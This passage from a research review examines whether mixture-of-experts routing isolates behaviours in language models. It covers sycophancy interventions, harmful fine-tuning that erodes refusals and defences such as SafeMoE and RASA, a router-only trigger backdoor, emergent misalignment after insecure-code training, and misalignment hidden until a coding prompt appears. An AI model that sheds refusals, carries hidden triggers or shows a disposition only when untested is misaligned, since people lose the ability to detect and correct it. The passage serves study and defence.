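#### When the label doesn't match the effect

Suppressing the experts for a behavior did not simply remove that behavior. On 100 mathematics problems, suppressing 200 planning experts made Qwen3's solutions 22% shorter, while suppressing execution experts made them 52% longer. Suppressing reflection experts made them 5% longer, even though reflection includes the repeated checking that makes solutions long.

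Suppressing the planning experts also didn't stop the model from planning, but mainly changed which plan it made. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng went back to 314 points in solutions by a related model, Qwen3.6, where it had already reached an answer and was about to begin a new step. With normal routing, the next plan was to try a new approach in 23 cases and to wrap up in another 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it was to try a new approach in 11 cases and to wrap up in 68.

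Across four models and four benchmarks, suppressing planning experts shortened the output by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of random experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 cases and often reduced accuracy. This comparison, which the faithfulness experiment lacked, shows that the choice of experts mattered. However, the researchers used development problems to choose the experts separately for each benchmark, so the result doesn't establish that one fixed set controls the habit across benchmarks.

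### Sycophancy and the limits of rerouting

Sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to agree with the user, is closer to the dispositions that worry safety researchers. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, measured it with pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in whether the user had stated an opinion. Let s be the logit of the answer that agrees with the opinion minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of the opinion is

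push = s(with opinion) − s(without opinion)

If s is −1 without the opinion and 2 with it, the push is 3. A model that would have agreed anyway has a push of zero, so agreement alone doesn't count as sycophancy.

To find the parts responsible, they swapped the activity of single components between the two versions of a question. They counted a component if inserting its activity from the version with the opinion into the neutral version produced the shift, and the reverse swap reduced it. They found five such experts in OLMoE and six in IBM's Granite, but none among the routed experts of Qwen1.5-MoE. In all three models, they also found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that carried the shift.

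They then compared several ways of reducing the push. The rerouting method came from *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026), which uses neutral and demographic prompts to find experts to reweight. The other two methods leave routing unchanged and subtract the hidden-state direction that the user's opinion adds from the components' outputs, either by a fixed amount or in proportion to its strength. Each cell gives the share of the push removed, then the GSM8K score as a percentage of the original.

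| Method | OLMoE | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 39%, 68% | 41%, 85% | 23%, 83% |
| Fixed subtraction | 42%, 72% | 38%, 75% | 31%, 65% |
| Proportional subtraction | 77%, 100% | 60%, 103% | 87%, 92% |

Rerouting removed less than half of the push toward sycophancy and hurt performance in mathematics. Proportional subtraction removed much more of the push and largely preserved performance in mathematics, though MMLU scores fell to between 80% and 86% of their original values. Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts run.

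The Qwen1.5-MoE result supports this most strongly, because subtraction worked there without any routed experts to target. In that model, the behavior seems to depend on attention, the always-on shared expert, or both. Routing cannot isolate the behavior from other text in either component. The comparison is less decisive for the other two models, where fixed subtraction did about as badly as rerouting. Much of the best method's advantage came from adjusting the correction to each input, which rerouting didn't do. All the measurements concern a single multiple-choice answer, not sycophancy in longer replies.

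### Safety training and routing drift

Whether safety behavior has its own experts matters in practice because developers want models to keep refusing harmful requests after later fine-tuning. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that reports safety behavior is unevenly distributed in these models, and often concentrated in a small share of their experts or neurons.

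Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. They call this safety routing drift and define it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original router's probabilities p and the fine-tuned router's probabilities q:

drift = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The drift is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a layer has two experts and their probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the drift is 0.19.

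They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary instructions and, separately, on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. With either dataset, drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together during training, and both rose more when the data included harmful examples. This correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, since any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated.

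Their defense, SafeMoE, provides better evidence because it intervenes on the drift. At intervals during fine-tuning, it runs the model on 100 harmful requests and penalizes any change in routing at the last token of each. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful requests after training on the mixed summaries. The middle column is for a defense that adds examples of safe answers to the training data.

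| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With safe examples added | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |

The models learned to summarize almost as well with SafeMoE as without it. In five larger models trained on purely harmful examples, SafeMoE reduced unsafe answers from 67–84% to 2–8%. It worked less well in OLMoE when the task was writing database queries, where 17% of answers remained unsafe.

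The penalty on changes in router scores may preserve refusals in two ways. The natural explanation is that it keeps sending harmful requests to the experts that handle refusals. However, router scores depend on the hidden state, so the penalty also discourages changes in the hidden state in every layer. The model may therefore keep refusing because it still represents the requests as harmful, whichever experts process them. Kim and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by forcing the original routing onto an ordinarily fine-tuned model and checking whether refusals returned, which would show that the routes were responsible.

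#### Repairing experts and router in turn

Liang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for models given additional safety training. When they restored the original routing in a model whose parameters had all been trained, most of the safety gain disappeared. The training had apparently trained the router to avoid certain experts without correcting the experts themselves, so inputs that reached them by another route could still produce the unsafe behavior.

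Their method, RASA, therefore alternates between training experts and training the router. It compares harmful requests that the model refuses with reworded versions that it answers, and selects the experts that run more often on the reworded versions. With the router frozen, it trains only these experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the reworded requests like the plain ones. The improvement remained when they restored the original routing, and they report near-perfect resistance to single-message attacks in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral.

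Training the experts without the router step made OLMoE refuse 12 percentage points more harmless requests in one test. Liang and colleagues explain that the updated experts change the hidden states that reach the routers, which then send more harmless requests to experts that now promote refusal. The method also misses some unsafe experts because it can only find those that its training attacks activate. Training only the router would leave the unsafe experts' weights unchanged.

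This is mixed evidence for isolation. A few experts contribute enough to unsafe answers for targeted training to help, but they are not reserved for unsafe text, since training them to refuse also affected harmless requests.

### A behavior that depends on a route

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates routing from the contents of the experts more sharply. The study froze every expert in OLMoE and fine-tuned only the router, using data that paired a trigger in the input with a target behavior. The model learned to produce the behavior when the trigger was present, and its accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed the same.

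The researchers then masked the expert in each layer that the trigger activated disproportionately, 16 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts in total. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, this reduced the rate of the target behavior on triggered inputs from about 0.998 to about 0.23. Masking matched experts as a placebo had little effect. Masking single layers and changing expert outputs directly both traced most of the reduction to a single expert in layer 2.

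Training added the behavior by changing the router, which learned to use this expert's existing output in a way that leads to the target behavior. The expert's weights never changed, so it can't contain anything new, although a standard ablation test would suggest that it contains the behavior. A developer could remove the behavior by restoring the old router weights and leaving the expert alone. Deleting the expert would also discard whatever it did before training.

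The researchers also examined the model without the contaminated training. Triggered inputs already favored the same route, but that route did not yet control the output. Paired detection, which compares expert use on triggered and clean inputs, would therefore have flagged this expert before the behavior existed. Because the routing difference was real in both models, only intervention could show which one had the behavior.

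A trigger is an unusually easy case for routing because it puts a recognizable signal in the input. Early layers respond strongly to token identity, which may be why one expert in layer 2 mattered so much. Deception has no such marker, since a dishonest answer about a drug and one about a contract may share no distinctive words.

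## Whether narrow fine-tuning spreads less in mixture-of-experts models

Emergent misalignment is a harder test of isolation than a trigger, because the bad behavior appears in text unrelated to the training data. If routing keeps the effects of training on insecure code inside experts that unrelated questions rarely use, mixture-of-experts models should become less misaligned than dense models, and the sparsest should be affected least. After this training, several small sparse models show little misalignment, but some of the largest show a lot. The experiments so far don't establish that routing caused either result.

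### Small sparse models with little misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, studies three models fine-tuned on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. It reports that sparser models tended to become less misaligned and proposes sparsity as a way to contain the effect.

| Model | Experts run per token, in each layer | Sparsity | Parameters used per token |
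|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 25% | 13 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 3 billion |

Three models are too few to support a strong conclusion. If sparsity had no effect, they would still fall in the predicted order one time in six, and a linear correlation among three points reaches the usual level of significance only above 0.997. The models rank in the same order by the last column as by sparsity, so the result would fit equally well if models that do less computation per token were less susceptible. The models' three developers also gave them different safety training.

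The study also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data. This comes closer to testing isolation, but what it shows about routing depends on how often the router sends unrelated questions to the tuned experts.

In January 2026, participants in a ten-day hackathon ran a similar test on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. The model has 128 experts per layer, uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and replaces much of its attention with Mamba layers, which carry forward a compressed summary of the preceding text. The participants trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure or secure code, either with LoRA or by updating all 31.8 billion parameters. They collected 1,200 answers to 24 questions from each of 34 saved versions and from the original model. No version gave more than seven misaligned answers out of 1,200, or about 0.6%.

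Their main explanation is that training on code changes the experts that handle code and leaves those that handle conversation mostly untouched. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure which experts ran or changed. Two of the four training runs updated every parameter, including those that every token uses, so in those runs routing can't have kept the update out of the shared parameters.

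The low rate itself is also uncertain. Each condition had only one run. A language model judged the answers of nine versions, while the participants checked the other 26 by searching for keywords and reading answers, which could miss subtler misalignment. They trained no dense model for comparison and instead used GPT-4o, whose well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions selected for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on the 48 questions its testers had fixed in advance.

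#### Harmless training data

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four mixture-of-experts models with dense models from the same developers. They trained the models on mathematics, so they were not testing emergent misalignment, which starts from harmful examples. They measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to 300 harmful requests before and after training. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the dense model first in each pair.

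| Dense and mixture-of-experts model | GSM8K | Long solutions without shortcuts | Long solutions with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.7 and −0.1 | −5.7 and −2.1 | +22.2 and +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini and Phi3.5-MoE | +5.8 and +0.7 | −6.8 and −0.7 | +21.3 and +5.7 |
| OLMo2-1B and OLMoE | +0.3 and −0.4 | +1.0 and −0.7 | +0.3 and +4.6 |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral | +11.3 and +14.2 | +0.3 and +29.2 | +7.7 and +36.0 |

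The first column of results is for ordinary solutions to grade-school problems. The other two are for longer solutions that the researchers had a language model rewrite, either to remove lazy reasoning habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, or to add them.

Yan and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable. That holds on average for GSM8K and two easier mathematics sets, but the mixture-of-experts average is worse on both sets of long solutions. Mixtral, which did worse than its dense partner on every set, accounts for only part of this. Without that pair, the mixture-of-experts average would be better for long solutions with shortcuts but still worse for those without.

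Mixtral is the least sparse of the four, so its results are compatible with an effect of sparsity. The way its developer trains models could also be the cause, because Mistral-7B, from the same developer, also had the largest increase on GSM8K among the dense models. The models in each pair use only roughly the same number of parameters per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than seven times as many parameters in total as Qwen3-4B.

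In the same study, Yan and colleagues switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in several Qwen3 models without fine-tuning them. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1% in the dense Qwen3-32B, but only from 7.4% to 14.1% in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B. No weights changed, so a gap between dense and sparse models can arise even when there is no training update to confine. The smaller dense model Qwen3-8B showed about the same increase as the sparse model, from 9.8% to 15.7%.

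### Large sparse models that become misaligned

The widest comparison suggests the opposite. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which also replicated the GPT-4o result, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code. They used LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers, with two random seeds for nearly every model. Each model then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

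The measure of emergent misalignment is the score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code. The subtraction removes any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general. If a model scores 8 after training on secure code and 5 after training on insecure code, the difference is +3.

| Model | Billions of parameters, total and per token | Experts run per token, in each layer | Difference with each seed | Seeds with significant misalignment |
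|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 and 37 | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | +3.06, +4.42 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 and 37 | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | +1.34, +2.29 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 and 22 | 8 of 128 | +1.02, +1.21 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 and 5 | 4 of 128 | +0.11, +0.35 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 and 70 | Dense | +0.99, +2.06 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 and 70 | Dense | +0.33, −0.37 | 0 of 2 |
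| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 and 3 | 8 of 128 | +0.34, +1.00 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 and 3 | 8 of 128 | +0.29, +0.24 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 and 4 | 4 of 32 | −1.46, −0.48 | 0 of 2 |

The other three models are dense, have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and showed no significant effect. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both mixture-of-experts models, became misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 is one of the sparsest models in the table. Qwen3-235B has the same sparsity as Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which showed no effect. Sparsity therefore doesn't prevent emergent misalignment or predict the differences among these models.

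A second team found the effect in Qwen3-235B and in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an even sparser model that runs about 2% of its experts for each token. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports the models' alignment scores out of 100 on the eight original questions. Qwen3-235B scored 93.1 before fine-tuning, 82.1 after fine-tuning on secure code and 61.0 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 88.8, 83.5 and 53.5. About a third of the drop in Qwen3-235B also occurred with secure code, but insecure code lowered the score by 21 points more than secure code did in Qwen3-235B and by 30 points more in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The same difference in GPT-4o was 28 points.

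#### Conflicting results for gpt-oss-20b

In Schreiber and Goldstein's test, gpt-oss-20b was slightly better aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, but the difference was not significant. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear effect in the same model. It gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, 11 after secure code and 81 after insecure code. Three of the four dense models in the study gave fewer misaligned answers than gpt-oss-20b after insecure code (63 for Gemma-2 9B, 35 for Llama-3.1 8B and 6 for Gemma-2 27B), while Gemma-2 2B gave more, with 97.

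Minegishi and colleagues asked direct questions such as "What is your wish?" and counted only answers with very low alignment scores, while Schreiber and Goldstein averaged scores for completed sentences. Differences in the tests or the training recipes could explain the disagreement. The proposed link between sparsity and containment is based on three models, including gpt-oss-20b, whose place in the ranking could change with the choice of questions.

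### Size, learning rate and the choice of data

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that model size matters more than architecture. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the strength of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters. They counted total parameters because training might affect all of them.

Their data can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture among the largest models, because every open model they tested above 70 billion parameters is a mixture-of-experts model and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's design. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models use more parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, but neither Llama model was consistently misaligned. Total size therefore fits the results better than computation per token does, though it may only reflect some other difference between these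 models. The researchers warn that the correlation could be due to the two largest effects or to differences between model families.

Minegishi and colleagues, however, found that larger Gemma models gave fewer misaligned answers. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used better datasets to induce emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require hundreds of billions of parameters, even if insecure code seldom causes it in small models.

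#### How long and how fast the model trains

Whether narrow fine-tuning appears to spread can depend on how long the model is trained. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps during a run of about 40 steps. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task with one seed and all of it with the other, but significant misalignment had not yet appeared. Training of Qwen3-235B reached step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other before the effect appeared. Researchers who stopped training DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 could have concluded that sparse models learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned.

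These stopping points are approximate, because an effect that was "not yet significant" may have been present but too small to detect. Still, the effect appears late in training, so a comparison between a dense and a sparse model is unfair if one has been trained further than the other.

Learning rate creates the same problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the gap between its secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. A rate that suits a dense model might be low for a sparse one, especially for experts that see only a small part of the data, and misalignment could then be rare because of the low rate.

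In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. If that holds generally, much of the apparent benefit of a gentler schedule comes from learning the data less thoroughly, and comparing models at equal loss would be fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of steps.

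#### Insecure code as a weak trigger

Fine-tuning on insecure code also has little broader effect on many dense models. The dense Qwen3-32B, for example, showed no such effect after training on insecure code, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Qwen3-30B-A3B's near-zero rate after training on insecure code is therefore what we might expect from a dense Qwen model of similar total size.

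Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o more than it does most models, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice in each of several fields, from health to car maintenance, misaligned GPT-4o even more. The paper attributes this to the way its researchers generated the advice, not to anything particular about code.

The apparent protection disappears when Schreiber and Goldstein use a stronger trigger, reckless medical advice. After training on it, all 12 models they tested scored significantly worse on the sentence-completion test. This test includes questions about harm and human safety, so some of the change may reflect medical recklessness applied to nearby subjects. Seven of the 12 models also got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training on bad medical advice thus affects behavior outside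 medicine in many models, but less widely than the sentence-completion results suggest.

#### Which parts the training changes

Most of these experiments were not designed to confine the update to the experts. Yan and colleagues, like Schreiber and Goldstein, added LoRA matrices to both the attention and feed-forward layers, so the behavior could also be learned in parameters that every token uses. A low rate under these conditions might mean that the behavior was learned mostly in the experts, or that the attention update was weak.

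Two studies that list the same target layers may also train different parts of a model. Some software stores all the experts in a layer as a single tensor, which a standard LoRA setting can skip. Training would then change attention but not the experts. Any comparison between architectures should report how many trainable parameters are in the experts.

### What a low rate leaves open

Suppose a sparse model writes insecure code after training but gives harmless answers to everything else. Routing could be responsible, but there are at least three other explanations. The model may have learned only to write insecure code, without acquiring a broader harmful disposition. It may have acquired that disposition but show it only in contexts that resemble the training data. Or the test may miss how its behavior changed.

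*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn only the narrow behavior without any help from routing, although the general solution is more stable and efficient. If a developer's safety training or the wording of the examples made the narrow solution easier to reach, the behavior would also seem to stay narrow in a dense model.

Misalignment can be extensive even when standard questions reveal little of it. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models were trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless, helpful answers. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and at most about 2% of GPT-4.1's. When a system prompt about coding preceded the questions, the rates for the models trained on 90% insecure code were 25% for GPT-4o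 and 43% for GPT-4.1. The researchers also found this pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, so a sparse model can also appear well aligned when it is not.

Schreiber and Goldstein's main test can also miss a change that occurs without any prompt about code. After training on insecure code, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-Instruct all passed the test with both seeds, but each became significantly less truthful on TruthfulQA with one of the two seeds. At least one of the two tests found damage in 15 cases, but both found it in only five of those.

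#### A path through attention

Even when misalignment does spread, the experts may not carry it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a dense model with 3 billion parameters separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they selected from 368 candidates the five attention heads whose output most strongly moved the original model's hidden state toward the one typical of misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

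As each fine-tuned model generated text, they replaced the outputs of its five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
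| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before, so the replacement did not reduce misalignment by making the model less coherent. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only nine questions, but replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets, for every version.

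This shows that much of the misalignment passed through a few attention heads, but not that training stored it there. A head's output depends on the hidden states it receives, and Haseeb and Tahir had also tuned the feed-forward layers. Replacing the head's output with the original model's therefore removes the effects of earlier feed-forward changes along with any change in the head itself.

Mixture-of-experts models also have attention heads, and every token passes through them. If these heads carry misalignment in large sparse models, confining part of the update to code experts would not be enough to stop it. Misalignment may also require changing very few parameters. Turner and colleagues induced it with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

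### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A convincing test would compare three models trained on the same text and given the same safety training: a sparse model, a dense model with as many parameters as the sparse model uses per token, and a dense model with as many parameters as the sparse model has in total. If the sparse model became less misaligned than both dense models after the same narrow fine-tuning, neither measure of size could explain the difference. If it behaved like the smaller dense model, computation per token would be the more likely cause.

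Researchers would fine-tune all three models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with several seeds for each. They would compare the models at equal loss on unseen examples of insecure code. They would also repeat the experiment with bad medical advice, in case insecure code is too weak a trigger, and use test questions that aren't about medicine. All the models would answer the questions with and without a prompt that resembles the training data.

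The experiment would use separate runs to fine-tune only the feed-forward layers, only attention, or both. The dense models need the same runs because, in any architecture, tuning feed-forward layers might spread misalignment less than tuning attention does. Only a larger difference in the sparse model would suggest that its experts limit the spread.

This would show whether the sparse architecture helps, but testing whether routing confines the effects of fine-tuning would require intervening on the experts. The researchers would first record which experts process the insecure code and how often the same experts run on unrelated questions. They could then restore the code experts' original weights, which would undo whatever training changed there, or force unrelated questions through the tuned experts, which would remove the barrier that routing supposedly provides.

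| Why misaligned answers are rare | Effect of forcing unrelated questions through the tuned experts | Effect of restoring the experts' original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Routing keeps unrelated questions away from a misaligned disposition | Misaligned answers become common | Misaligned answers also disappear under coding prompts |
| The model learned only to write insecure code | Little change in alignment | Insecure code disappears, with no wider disposition to remove |
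| Shared parameters hold a disposition that appears only in coding contexts | Little change in alignment | Misaligned answers remain under coding prompts |

Both interventions need controls like the random heads in Haseeb and Tahir's study. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* masked one expert in every layer to suppress a triggered behavior and used matched placebo experts as controls. Forced routing is likely to disturb a model whatever the experts contain, so the researchers should force the same routes in the model trained on secure code and compare the two models.

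If forcing the routes had no effect, it would mean that sending unrelated questions to other experts is not what keeps the answers harmless. Routing might still have affected how the experts learned the behavior during training. An expert changed by training on insecure code may respond to a question about philosophy much as it did before, and a feed-forward layer in a dense model could do the same.

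## Training experts to hold one kind of data or behavior

A developer can also decide in advance which parameters will learn from which examples, so that separation doesn't depend on what the router learns. Researchers have mostly tried this on knowledge developers might want to remove, such as virology. They have tested it less often on a model's behavior, and the main such test in language models dates from October 2026.

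### Experts assigned to labeled domains

The most direct approach is to train each expert on one domain and combine the experts afterwards. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) describes how Branch-Train-MiX (2024) trains several dense models on different domains, turns their feed-forward networks into experts, and trains a router to choose among them. The experts are then trained together, so each can learn from any domain. FlexOlmo (2025) is stricter because it keeps the original model as one of the experts and freezes attention and the other shared parameters, so training on a domain changes only that domain's expert.

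Unlike EMO's document pools, both methods need domain labels. Wang and colleagues, who developed EMO, argue that such labels are often ambiguous and that fixed domains make a model harder to adapt to new domains.

### Why post-training reached the shared layers

FlexOlmo's rule worked for pretraining, but Morrison and colleagues found that it failed when they tried to change a model's behavior. They started with a post-trained dense model of 7 billion parameters and added experts for math, code, tool use and safety. They trained each new expert separately alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward networks, and let the shared parameters change only at certain stages.

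| Stage of training | Shared parameters that could change |
|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the domain | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | All, including attention |

The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of function calls when the embeddings and output layer were frozen, and 46.4 when both were unfrozen. A model without tool training scored 19.6. Function calls use special tokens that the original model had never learned, and an expert's feed-forward network can't supply embeddings for them. In reinforcement learning on math, freezing the shared parameters kept the reward from rising. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks store well, while post-training also has to change things like the model's attention patterns.

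After training, they averaged the changed shared parameters across the experts, merged everything into one model and trained a router. This averaging breaks the condition of confined writing, because part of what reinforcement learning on math had taught the model was now in the attention layers and would remain there if someone deleted the math expert.

The safety expert is a partial exception. It learned to refuse harmful requests through supervised fine-tuning alone, so attention stayed frozen, and it scored 94.6 on safety, compared with 51.3 for the original model. A model can therefore learn a disposition without changing attention. However, the embeddings and output layer did change, and the freezing tests covered tool use and math but not safety.

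Adding the safety expert to a merged model that already had the other three raised its safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed the scores in the other six categories by no more than 1.9 points. However, refusal was not confined to the safety expert. A model with only the math expert added scored 69.5 on safety, probably because the math examples were accompanied by general instruction data. A math expert trained without that data scored 43.2.

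The merged model also works best when all five experts run on every token. When only three ran, its math score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. With all five running, the router sends all text to every expert and can only vary the gate weights.

### Choosing which weights an example may change

Gradient masking separates learning without requiring separate training runs. The developer labels the examples and specifies which weights each kind may change. In the simplest version, the update to weight θⱼ from example x is

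Δθⱼ = −η mⱼ(x) ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

where L is the loss, η is the learning rate, and the mask mⱼ(x) is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if not. A frozen weight has a mask of 0 for every example. Here the mask depends on the example, so a weight can learn from novels and be closed to virology. All the weights may still take part in processing the example.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the general method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method blocks gradients at chosen points in the network. In their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, they picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and directed the learning from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons.

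At first the damage was not selective. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 training steps on ordinary text to repair the damage, and an attempt to restore the biology with two examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology texts and 0.03 higher on web text. The gap was almost the same when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen tokens out of the biology score, so the neurons had learned more than those tokens.

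They call this wider effect absorption. Once training on labeled examples has built features in the chosen region, similar unlabeled examples use those features too. This reduces the error that would otherwise cause the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption seems to occur only if the region is active on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design in which each domain's expert runs only on text labeled with that domain. When some of the labels were missing, deleting the DEMix expert for the unwanted stories removed nothing, because the other expert had learned from the unlabeled stories.

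In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied masks directly to the weights, as in the formula. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Training on articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the model normally on the remaining articles.

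After deleting the masked model's reserved weights, the researchers trained it on biology again to try to restore the lost knowledge. This took 350 steps, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed. A model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a standard method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its hidden states on unwanted text, needed only 50. The masked model's general performance was about what an ordinary model reaches with 5% less computation.

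Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small feed-forward module to every layer for each restricted subject. Their design, GRAM, has no learned router. The data label determines which module runs in training, and the developer chooses which modules to switch on in each deployment. Models with modules removed closely matched models trained without the corresponding data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

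The most useful result for isolation came when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in an 800-million-parameter model. They measure a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same loss. On the subjects they had tried to remove, GRAM scored 0.60, while a model trained on filtered data scored 0.85 because it had learned from all the restricted text that the filter missed. Even in the fully labeled version of this model, GRAM didn't strictly confine learning, because batches of restricted text also updated the shared parameters half of the time. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning and later training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

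### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

These three methods act during a model's initial training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to separate knowledge that a trained mixture-of-experts model already has. Their method, REX, adds new experts, shifts hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes them before the developer releases the model. They tested it on biosecurity and cybersecurity in three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and runs 8 of 256 routed experts per token, plus a shared expert.

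The first step is to find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. For each expert i, REX computes

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

where f is how often the router selects the expert. This is the same kind of difference that Fayyaz and colleagues used to find experts for steering. REX copies the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer, along with their rows in the router. It then scales down the originals, by half in the Qwen biosecurity run, so that they compete less with their copies.

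REX then trains the model on both kinds of text, with attention, embeddings, the output layer and the shared expert frozen. Both kinds can update the router, but hazardous text can otherwise update only the copied experts, and general text only the original ones. On general text, REX also sets the copies' logits to minus infinity before the top-k selection, so the router can select only the original experts.

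Two additional losses train the router to keep the texts apart once this block is gone. Let z be the average share of gate weight that goes to the copies. For Qwen, the first loss is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

If the copies receive 60% of the gate weight on hazardous text, the loss is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. It becomes zero at 75%.

An average can satisfy this loss while a copy still runs on some general tokens. The second loss therefore compares h, the highest logit of any copy, with s, the lowest logit that would get an original expert selected:

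30 · max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

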